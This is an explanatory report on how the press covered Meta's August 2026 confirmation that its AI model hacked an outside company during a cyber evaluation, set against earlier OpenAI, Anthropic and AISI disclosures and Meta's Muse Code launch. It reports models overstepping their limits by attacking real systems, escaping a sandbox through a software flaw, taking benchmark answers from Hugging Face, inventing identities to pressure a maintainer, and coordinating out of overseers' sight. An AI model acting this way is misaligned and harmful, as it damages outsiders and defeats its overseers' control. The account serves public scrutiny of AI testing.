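# How the press reported Meta's August 2026 disclosure that its AI model hacked another company

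## The disclosures that came before Meta's, from July to 4 August 2026

In early August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that one of its AI models had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. News outlets described Meta as the third AI lab in about two weeks to admit such an incident, after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. How accurate that description is depends on the earlier disclosures. Between 16 July and 4 August four organisations published five accounts of AI models acting against real systems, and those accounts differ on how the models got onto the internet.

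### How labs test a model's hacking ability

A cyber evaluation measures how well an AI model can hack by instructing it to attack practice targets. Developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates Anthropic's programme to February 2025, when the company gave one model a set of 40 exercises. Anthropic has added harder sets as the models have improved.

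Those 40 were capture-the-flag exercises, which *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) described as a basic cybersecurity test. The player must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a practice target. An AI player reads a short fictional scenario, in which it might be an employee of a made-up company, learns that the flag is on another machine on the network, and tries to break in. The testers don't prescribe a method because they want to see what the model comes up with, so it may try routes they never planned for.

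The practice targets sit in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet and from real systems. Designers make it realistic because they would learn little about real networks from a test on an obviously fake one. Anthropic pointed out that when practice targets look real, the model has no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

Released models come with classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. Testers switch them off for a cyber evaluation because they can't tell from a blocked request whether the model could have carried out the attack. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests still had their ordinary safety training, while OpenAI (2026) described its own test models as having "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they refused fewer hacking tasks than the public versions would. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without the filters is safe only if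 the sandbox contains the model.

### Irregular, the outside tester

Labs do some of this testing themselves and hire outside firms for the rest. The security company Irregular ran the test of Meta's model, as well as the tests behind Anthropic's disclosure and one of OpenAI's disclosures. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, according to *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models*, a profile in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. It has offices in Israel and the United States, Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

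The company was called Pattern Labs until 2025. In September of that year, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs it worked with. Globes, in *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), reported CNBC's assessment that only a few organisations can run advanced cyber tests of AI models. It named the non-profit evaluator METR and Apollo Research as two others. A fault in one supplier's set-up could therefore affect several rival labs at once.

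Irregular described its testing process in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its own account, dated 14 August. Before a model's release, it typically runs thousands of simulations or more on that model and at least one older model for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours. One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The engineers invented a name for the company. They usually check that an invented name is not already in use, but this time the check missed a little-known real domain.

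Irregular also defended giving models controlled internet access in some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet and that a simulation without it can be too unrealistic to be useful. But Irregular said the access was unintentional in the tests that went wrong.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, 16 and 21 July

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure, the live systems that run its services. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, and the log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did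 not yet know whose model was behind the agent, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

Neither guess was right. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which were undergoing an internal cyber evaluation. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that helped isolate them. They then went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, and took test solutions from its live database. OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths for the narrow goal of doing well on the benchmark, and called the incident unprecedented.

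On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used publicly exposed login details on other companies' services: four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else of comparable severity. On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour.

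*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported the publication of the full findings on 26 August, three weeks after the Meta story broke. Reporters writing about Meta in early August therefore had only OpenAI's preliminary version to compare it with. The final version was more critical of OpenAI. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and the company now blamed a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security.

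### Anthropic, 30 July

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began reading old test transcripts on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs (each one attempt by a model at one exercise) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or roughly one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

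All six runs took place in, or in contact with, test environments that Irregular provided. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until the July review. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

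Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead, eventually getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. At some point in each of these runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

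In the second incident, a single run of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third incident, also a single run, involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

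At this point, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software set-up around the model). It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

Anthropic later revised much of this account. Its second assessment (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026 during a test of an early Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* helps date the assessment. The July search had missed the relevant transcripts. The total rose to seven runs, so newspapers in August had correctly reported Anthropic's figures, but those figures were too low.

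The more important revision concerned the models' conduct. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, which suggests that its much-noted stop in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic now faulted its models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, that is, reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still thought that a properly isolated test environment would have prevented all four incidents.

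### AISI and OpenAI, 4 August

The next disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. On Tuesday 4 August it published an *Incident Report* (2026) about one of its own cyber evaluations. Seven models had made 122 attempts at a challenge set in two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In 10 of those attempts, an AI agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

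Ten in 122 is about 8 percent, nearly two thousand times Anthropic's rate, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic searched a large archive of runs in which a model could have got online. AISI reported on a single evaluation, in which it deliberately gave every agent internet access from the start so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The concentration in one model is more informative. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs that went out of bounds were Mythos 5's, about one in five of its 43 attempts.

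In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI described the attempts as unsuccessful and found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged, however, that some actions had limited effects outside the test and that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempts. The institute had never before seen this kind of deception occur so clearly without prompting.

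AISI accepted part of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went outside that scope even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the activity within about an hour. The institute could not tell when, or to what extent, the agents had recognised that their targets were real. Willison (2026), a software developer, introduced the report with the words "It happened again" in a blog post the next day.

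OpenAI's second disclosure, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 4 August 2026 and links to the report AISI published that day. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* (2026) covered the two together. OpenAI had therefore disclosed two separate sets of incidents before the news about Meta became public, the second just one day earlier.

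One of the post's two subjects was OpenAI's share of the AISI incident, which AISI had told the company about on 3 August. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions had involved real outside accounts and services. The more worrying one was an attempt to make attack code reachable from the internet, and OpenAI saw no sign that it had worked. In its prompt, AISI had listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but it had not explained what they were allowed to do with their internet access.

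The other matter was a new incident in Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, which Irregular had reported to OpenAI on 29 July. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a human set-up error had given it to them. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way.

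This closely resembles what happened with Claude Opus 4.7, and the victim was apparently the same. Irregular wrote in August that models from a few of its customers had targeted the one real domain, and that the domain's security was weak enough for most leading models to break in. It therefore thought the episode revealed little about any particular model.

OpenAI's post also said that Irregular had told the company about related incidents at "other labs", which implied that at least one lab besides Anthropic had yet to go public. Meta disclosed its breach within a day, and Google did so in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular confirmed that month that it had told the developers in late July and that all four companies' breaches were part of one issue. That description is questionable. Irregular's August account traced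 the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident.

### An escape and an open connection

A model escapes a sandbox, in the strict sense, when it gets out of a closed environment by defeating its barriers. OpenAI's models did this to reach Hugging Face. The models in Irregular's tests had no barrier to defeat, because people had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic drew this contrast on 30 July, writing that Claude had reached the internet through "an open path" while OpenAI's models had exploited a flaw to break their isolation. OpenAI described its own Irregular incident in much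 the same way on 4 August.

All the companies had reasons to like this distinction, since a set-up error sounds less alarming than a model that breaks out. Irregular, which had made the error, was keen to stress that its tests had involved no "sandbox escape". The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was relying on Irregular's investigation, but Anthropic had its own transcripts. The Record was more sceptical and pressed Irregular over what it was withholding, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, but it still separated the Hugging Face breach, "a genuine sandbox escape", from the cases that Irregular's misconfiguration had caused. In November Lahav gave Bloomberg a plainer explanation, saying that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and citing time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular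 CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

The distinction covers only how a model reached the internet, not how it behaved there, and ranking the cases by behaviour gives a different order. Mythos 5 did not need to escape in Irregular's test, but it went to such lengths to publish its package that even Anthropic, in its lenient July account, called the behaviour less than ideal. AISI's agents had permission to be online and did not escape either, but one of them invented people to deceive a stranger.

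## How the story broke on 5 August 2026, the day Meta launched Muse Code

A leak, not an announcement by Meta, revealed on Wednesday 5 August 2026 that the company's AI model had hacked another company. Meta launched Muse Code, its first AI coding agent, the same day. Some reporters treated the launch and the breach as one story, and they disagreed about whether the breach became public on Wednesday or Thursday. The time stamps on their articles, converted to US Eastern time (four hours behind UTC), settle most of that disagreement.

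### The launch

A coding agent reads existing code, plans a change, writes it and tests it with little supervision, while a simpler assistant only suggests a few lines. Campbell (2026) reported in Engadget, in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*, that Muse Code runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The trade publication Verdict described several commands, including one that turns an assignment into a plan the user must approve and another that stress-tests the plan. The tool also logs every model call, approval and edit so that it can resume a long job after an interruption.

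SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) credited Muse Code to Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 and runs its Superintelligence Labs unit. Business Standard's *Meta debuts AI coding agent Muse Code* (2026) reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg unveiled it himself.

Muse Code uses a model called Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta released with it. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, described the model as a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1 and said Meta had trained the model and the tool together, on work that included generating whole code repositories. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 less than a month earlier, on 9 July, claiming that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse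 Spark*. According to the leak, Muse Spark 1.1 was also the model that had broken into another company.

Meta launched Muse Code on 5 August. Willison posted the extracts from Meta's announcement that day, and SiliconANGLE wrote that evening that Meta had announced the product in a blog post "today". The hour is less certain, but Campbell's article went up at 5:57 pm, so Meta had launched Muse Code by then.

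### The leak and Meta's confirmation

Jyoti Mann of The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business, broke the story of the breach, citing "people familiar with the matter". One of them said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems, and that a sandbox setup error had let the model reach the public internet. Mann's sources also identified Irregular as the outside firm involved in the test.

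Mann's article was out before 7:31 pm, when the Korea Times posted Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). The Reuters report credited The Information in its headline and first sentence. Reuters had obtained a statement from Irregular, but Meta "did not immediately respond" to its request for comment. Meta had already given its first known confirmation to The Information, telling the site through a spokesperson that Irregular caused the misconfiguration and that the model then exploited a security vulnerability.

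Reuters soon had its own answer from Meta. At 8:07 pm the Toronto news channel CP24 posted Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), which began "Meta said on Wednesday". Both times come from sites that republish Reuters copy, so Reuters may have published each version a little earlier. It appears to have updated a single article, because a letter that the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released later in August cites the new headline with a web address that still contains the words of the old one.

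After the update, Reuters no longer told readers that the news had begun with a leak. In a longer version, which the South African site Daily Maverick posted at 12:39 am on Thursday, Reuters credited The Information only with the name of the model and some details of the breach.

Gold (2026) wrote in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson had "confirmed" the breach on Wednesday and that The Information had reported it first. It is unclear exactly when CNN published. Willison (2026) linked to CNN's report in a post marked 12:25 am on 6 August, with no time zone, explaining that The Information "had the scoop" but kept it behind a paywall. If that time is in UTC, CNN had published by 8:25 pm Eastern on Wednesday. If it is in US Pacific time, CNN had published by 3:25 am Eastern on Thursday.

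CBS News published *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* at 11:50 pm on Wednesday. It wrote that Meta had "revealed" the breach that day in a statement provided to CBS News. That word gives Meta too much credit, because the company gave news organisations a few sentences after the breach had leaked, and its blog post that day was about Muse Code. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published their own long accounts at times they chose. Meta's "disclosure" was its confirmation of a leaked story.

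Meta may not have meant to keep the breach secret. Constantin reported that Irregular had told the developers about their incidents in late July, so by 5 August Meta had probably known for about a week. OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular, and Anthropic published a week after starting its transcript review, so Meta was not obviously slower than either. Meta told reporters that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. It may have been planning its own announcement, though no outlet reported such a plan.

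### Wednesday or Thursday

Reuters, CNN and CBS all dated Meta's statement to Wednesday 5 August, but the Associated Press (AP) story, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026), quoted the same statement and began "Meta said Thursday". One copy of AP's story, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company due to 'misconfiguration'* (2026), is timestamped 6:02 pm on Thursday, about 18 hours after the CBS article, which is credited jointly to CBS and AP.

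The most likely explanation is that AP got the statement directly from Meta on Thursday and gave that day as its date. If so, the date was correct for AP's own exchange with the company, but readers would have thought the news was a day newer than it was.

Fortune's version is harder to defend because it dated the first report to the wrong day. At 3:00 pm on Thursday it published *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), with a headline that ended "one day after Muse Code launch". The article correctly put the launch on Wednesday but said The Information "first reported" the breach on Thursday. Reuters copy crediting The Information had been online since 7:31 pm New York time on Wednesday, more than 19 hours before Fortune published. Time zones can't explain the error, because it was then still Wednesday everywhere in the United States. Meta confirmed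 the incident to Fortune by email, possibly on Thursday, but that would not change when the story broke. In early December 2026 the article still had the same headline and no correction.

Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), broadcast on National Public Radio (NPR) on 8 August, correctly reported that Meta's statement came "the same day" as Zuckerberg's announcement of Muse Code. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), published on Thursday evening, also dated the disclosure to Wednesday, 5 August.

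Fortune's small error weakened the magazine's own angle. The launch and the first reports of the breach were probably hours apart, which is more striking than a day.

### Why the launch made it a business story

Muse Code entered a market where its main rivals were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Osmonbekov said coding agents are among the first AI products that businesses will pay "meaningful money" for, because the agents can work unsupervised. AFP's *Meta chases OpenAI, Anthropic with new AI coding app* (2026) also presented the launch as part of a contest for customers and revenue.

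Meta's prices also suggest how much it wanted to catch up. Willison listed the standard rate for Muse Spark 1.2 as $1.25 per million input tokens (the small units of text a model processes) and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products pay $0.10 and $0.20, a discount of more than 90 percent.

Meta had to admit to a breach on the day it began offering a coding agent, just after both rivals had admitted to their own. This undercut any advantage that Meta, as a newcomer, might have hoped to gain from their admissions. The breaches were awkward for any company selling a coding agent, because customers pay for its ability to act without supervision and the models had used that ability against outsiders. Osmonbekov's article quoted an industry analyst who expected the labs to lose business over the incidents.

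Fortune's business angle was reasonable, but the breach and the product are less closely linked than its headline suggests. Nobody reported that Muse Code had any part in the breach, which happened in a cyber evaluation. Huo reminded listeners that models on sale have more safeguards.

The best argument for a connection is that Muse Code runs on the direct successor to Muse Spark 1.1. A prospective customer could fairly ask whether Meta had changed anything between the two versions that affects how the model behaves when it encounters a real system. Osmonbekov did not raise this and never named the model, although The Information had named it the day before. The Fortune article therefore based the connection on the two dates, one of which was wrong.

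### What the timing can show

Neither Fortune nor NPR said outright that the launch and the news of the breach were connected. Fortune's headline joined them with a dash. On NPR, Huo introduced the point with "I'll point out" and moved on without saying what it meant. A leak brought the breach to public attention, which counts against any suspicion that Meta released the bad news that day so the launch would distract from it. Meta did choose when to launch Muse Code, and it chose to answer reporters.

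Someone could instead have timed the leak to spoil the launch. That person would have needed to know the launch date and want to embarrass Meta, and no outlet has reported evidence of either. The Information's "people familiar with the matter" could be staff at Meta, Irregular or another company that knew about the incidents. An unnamed source also told CNN's Gold that the test had a rare "issue in the setup" and that evaluations have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves room for mistakes. This person sounds more like someone defending the testers than someone trying to embarrass Meta, but may not be one of The Information's sources.

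Ordinary reporting explains the date at least as well. OpenAI's post of 4 August gave reporters an obvious reason to ask which other labs were involved, and because of Irregular's warnings in late July, more people could already answer. Interest in the subject was also high that week. AISI published its report on the Tuesday, and on the Wednesday, according to Osmonbekov, OpenAI researchers said the models behind the Hugging Face breach had used an internal messaging board to help each other without the company's knowledge. Mann may have started work before any of this, so it is plausible, but not established, that the OpenAI post prompted the story.

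On this account, the overlap with the launch was a coincidence, and not a very remarkable one. If the story was equally likely to break on any day in the two weeks after Irregular's warnings, the chance that it would break on the day Muse Code launched was one in 14. But Fortune thought even a supposed one-day gap was worth a headline, so the days on either side should count too, which raises the chance to about one in five. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the shared date proves little without evidence about the sources' motives.

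Meta probably launched Muse Code before The Information published its story on 5 August, but the order is uncertain. Campbell's article shows that Muse Code was out by 5:57 pm, and the first Reuters item shows that The Information had published by 7:31 pm. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so Meta may have known that the story was coming when it launched Muse Code.

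## What Meta said and what it left out

Meta's answer to reporters on 5 August was three sentences long, about 70 words. It named the contractor at fault but not the model, the victim or the date of the breach. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* identified the spokesperson who confirmed the breach to Bloomberg as Andy Stone. Outlets quoted different parts of the statement, so readers have to combine several reports to get the full text.

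### The statement, clause by clause

Meta began by citing a "misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", as quoted in Calcalist's *Meta AI model escaped testing environment in latest AI security incident*. This blamed Irregular more directly than either rival had. Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and OpenAI had written of "a testing-environment misconfiguration" without saying whose it was. Meta did not explain what Irregular had set up wrongly, and two days later Senator Blunt Rochester's office sent a letter asking for a specific description.

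Meta said the mistake had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation", but did not say which model. The name Muse Spark 1.1 came only from the leak. SiliconANGLE used the name in its headline, though it pointed out that Meta had not specified the model. Calcalist and Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) wrongly attributed the name to Meta, the first by introducing it with "According to the company" and the second by including it in a sentence that quoted Meta's statement. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed the identification.

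Meta said in its second sentence, which Ortutay quoted, that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Exploiting a vulnerability means using a weakness in a system to do something its owner has not allowed, which could be anything from getting past one carelessly chosen setting to taking over a network. Meta did not say what the weakness was or what the model did after exploiting it. Reporters supplied the words "hacked" and "breached", which do not appear in the quoted parts of the statement but are a fair reading of it.

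Meta ended the sentence by saying the model had acted "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies". This was reassuring but hard to check, because the earlier instances differed so much. One Claude model had got into a live database, another had published malicious software, and OpenAI's models had broken out of their sandbox to reach Hugging Face. Judging by Meta's first sentence, a breakout like OpenAI's was unlikely, but readers could not tell which of the other incidents Meta's model had resembled.

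*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) was among the articles that carried the last sentence of Meta's statement, which began, "Meta learned of this when Irregular notified us". Meta thus admitted that it had not noticed the breach itself. Anthropic had found its own incidents by searching old transcripts, and on 30 July it encouraged other labs to run similar reviews. Meta did not say whether it had started one, or whether this was the only incident it knew of.

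Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" but gave no date. Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a running list whose newest entry is from October, includes no such retrospective.

### Irregular's reply

Irregular also gave reporters a statement. It told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had made public the week before, denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and said "There are no current open issues". It also promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely. Cyber Daily quoted this version of the statement at length. Irregular told Calcalist that it had since resolved the problem, and told Huo that the way onto the real internet had been easy to find.

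"Exact same" is more useful than Meta's "similar" because it points to one rival's report, but that report described three incidents. Irregular narrowed this down on 14 August, when it wrote that every public disclosure after Anthropic's stemmed from a single scenario, the one in which the invented company name matched a real domain. Irregular did not name Meta, but only OpenAI and Meta had by then followed Anthropic in disclosing breaches from Irregular's tests, so the description almost certainly covers Meta's case.

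The claim about open issues can only have referred to unfixed faults at Irregular, not undisclosed incidents. By 14 August, Irregular knew of Google's break-ins, which did not become public until September. Irregular's audit was also still running then, and Meta was still investigating. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on 7 August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a new containment process, which goes well beyond correcting one setting.

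### Who stated what

The table sorts the main points by who vouched for them. Its last column gives the source or, for unknowns, the best available estimate.

| Point | Standing | Source or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access | Stated by Meta | Calcalist |
| The model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service | Stated by Meta | Ortutay |
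| Meta found out from Irregular | Stated by Meta | Maundrill |
| The cause was the one Anthropic had disclosed | Stated by Irregular | Cyber Daily |
| The model did not escape a sandbox | Stated by Irregular | Cyber Daily |
| Irregular has fixed the fault | Stated by Irregular | Calcalist |
| The affected parties have had notice | Stated by Irregular | Irregular, without naming Meta |
| The model was Muse Spark 1.1 | Reported only by The Information's unnamed sources | The Information |
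| The model changed the victim's internal systems | Reported only by The Information's unnamed sources | The Information |
| The victim | Unknown | Probably the owner of a little-known domain |
| The date of the breach | Unknown | Before 30 July, probably before 9 July |
| The model's instructions | Unknown | Irregular described the scenario in general terms |
| The harm done | Unknown | No estimate |
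| The time to detection | Unknown | Probably 18 days or more |

Only one of The Information's sources, an unnamed person, gave the model's name and described changes to the victim's systems. Reuters attributed the claim about the changes to The Information's report, SiliconANGLE attributed it to Reuters, and Cyber Daily stated it as fact. A reader might have taken these for three separate confirmations, but all three relied on the same source.

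Nobody has named the victim. If Irregular's August account covers Meta's case, the most likely victim is the owner of the domain that Claude and OpenAI's models had also attacked. Irregular mentioned one model that ended up on a different site with a similar name, but that model picked up publicly posted credentials, which is a weaker match for Meta's phrase about exploiting a vulnerability.

Irregular fixed the fault before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, so the breach happened before then. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, contained results from Irregular's tests. If The Information's source named the right model, and the breach happened during those pre-release tests, it took place before 9 July. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Willison, reported that Google's models broke into companies during Irregular's tests in May, so a date in spring or early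 summer is plausible.

Meta did not describe the model's instructions. In the scenario Irregular wrote about, the instructions named the target and gave the internal addresses where models should find it, and did not tell them to attack the real domain. To help the fictional malicious employee, a model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported telling their models that they had no internet access. It is not known whether Meta's model was told the same. If it was, it had more reason to mistake a real website for part of the exercise.

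Of the details Meta left out, the harm done is the hardest to establish. Irregular listed what models had done at the real domain, including exploiting vulnerabilities, extracting credentials and getting into a production database. The list doesn't mention changes to the victim's systems, but Irregular offered it only as examples, so it neither supports nor contradicts The Information's source. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Its customers are the AI labs, not the companies that the models attacked, and Alan Woodward, the University of Surrey professor, told The Record that where Irregular placed this statement could mislead readers. The Record was less fair when it reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties knew. Irregular wrote twice in its post that they had been notified, though it didn't say when.

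Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July, so a breach before 9 July would have gone unnoticed for at least 18 days. Irregular explained that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, and that monitoring software flags nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious. That reasonably explains why the logs were hard to read, but not why nobody checked whether the sandbox could reach the internet, which is a much simpler test.

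### What Anthropic and OpenAI had told

Anthropic's report of 30 July covered most of what Meta left out. It gave the size of the review, the models involved, each model's actions in order, the cause, and the changes Anthropic was making. Anthropic labelled the report provisional, writing that it "reflects our current understanding". On 31 August it followed with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which announced an in-depth analysis of those incidents and of the one at AISI.

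On the day Meta gave its three sentences, OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton gave more detail at Black Hat, a security conference, about how OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face. Robinson (2026) reported in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* that the models exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the isolated machines, and then moved to a machine that had internet access. But OpenAI was in a much better position to explain than Meta, because it had run the test itself and had disclosed the incident two weeks earlier.

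OpenAI's post of 4 August is a fairer comparison. It concerned the same contractor and the same fault, and OpenAI published it only six days after hearing from Irregular, whose audit was unfinished. The post was still more informative than Meta's statement. OpenAI said when Irregular had notified it, what type of exercise was involved, how a model had come to attack a real website, and what the model did there, all without identifying the victim. The unfinished audit therefore does not by itself explain why Meta said so little.

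### Whether Meta should have said more

Meta had some good reasons to be brief. The story leaked while the company was still investigating, and a hasty account could easily have been wrong. Even Anthropic, which had its own transcripts and chose its own publication date, later had to revise its count of incidents and its view of the models' behaviour. Meta may also have had less evidence. Irregular wrote in August that testers and labs need to agree in advance on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts, which suggests that the existing arrangements had not worked well.

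The victim deserved some protection too. It had not agreed to take part in a test, and Irregular described its security as poor, so a detailed account might have led other attackers to it.

Some companies said even less. Google learned of its own incidents in July but decided they did not warrant disclosure, because its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Meta confirmed its breach the same evening.

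But these reasons explain only some of the omissions. Meta could have named the model, given the date of Irregular's notice and said whether it was checking its other tests, all without exposing the victim. When it introduced its safety reports for new models, Meta had also promised to share "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". A test in which the model broke into another company clearly fell short.

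By comparison, AISI published a technical report within a week of detecting its incident, giving the models' names, the number of actions and the times of detection. The Record used that report to show how little detail Irregular's post gave. Woodward complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Meta's statement gave outsiders even less to check, though AISI had the advantage of running its own test.

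Meta's vagueness also left room for speculation. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Maundrill that the labs' discovery of the same problem at the same time was either "a stunt" or a sign that they had not been paying attention. Anthropic's review and Irregular's warnings explain the timing, so the stunt theory is weak, but Meta's statement included nothing that would have helped a reader reject it.

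Huo called the statement "very brief and vague" and reported that Meta would not disclose more about what its model had done. Both adjectives are fair, but the vagueness is more serious. Few companies could have produced a full account that evening, but Meta could have named the model instead of writing "one of our models" without making the statement longer.

### What was already public about the model's hacking ability

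Reporters could check how capable the model was without waiting for the retrospective. Meta and Irregular had already published assessments of two versions, the original Muse Spark (sometimes called 1.0) and Muse Spark 1.1. The version matters because Meta's view of the risk changed between them. CNN's Gold wrote only "Muse Spark", so readers could not tell which assessment applied.

In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the original model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower", mainly because its hacking skills fell well short of the level that worried the company. But by July, Meta could not rule out "high risk" for the new version without safeguards, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. "High risk" meant that the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack. With safeguards, Meta again rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

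| Measure | Muse Spark (1.0) | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 capture-the-flag challenges, solved on a single attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym: known flaws in real software, reproduced on a single attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Irregular's atomic tasks: 40 tests of separate hacking skills, solved on a single attempt | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| CyScenarioBench: Irregular's multi-stage attacks, completed at least once | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
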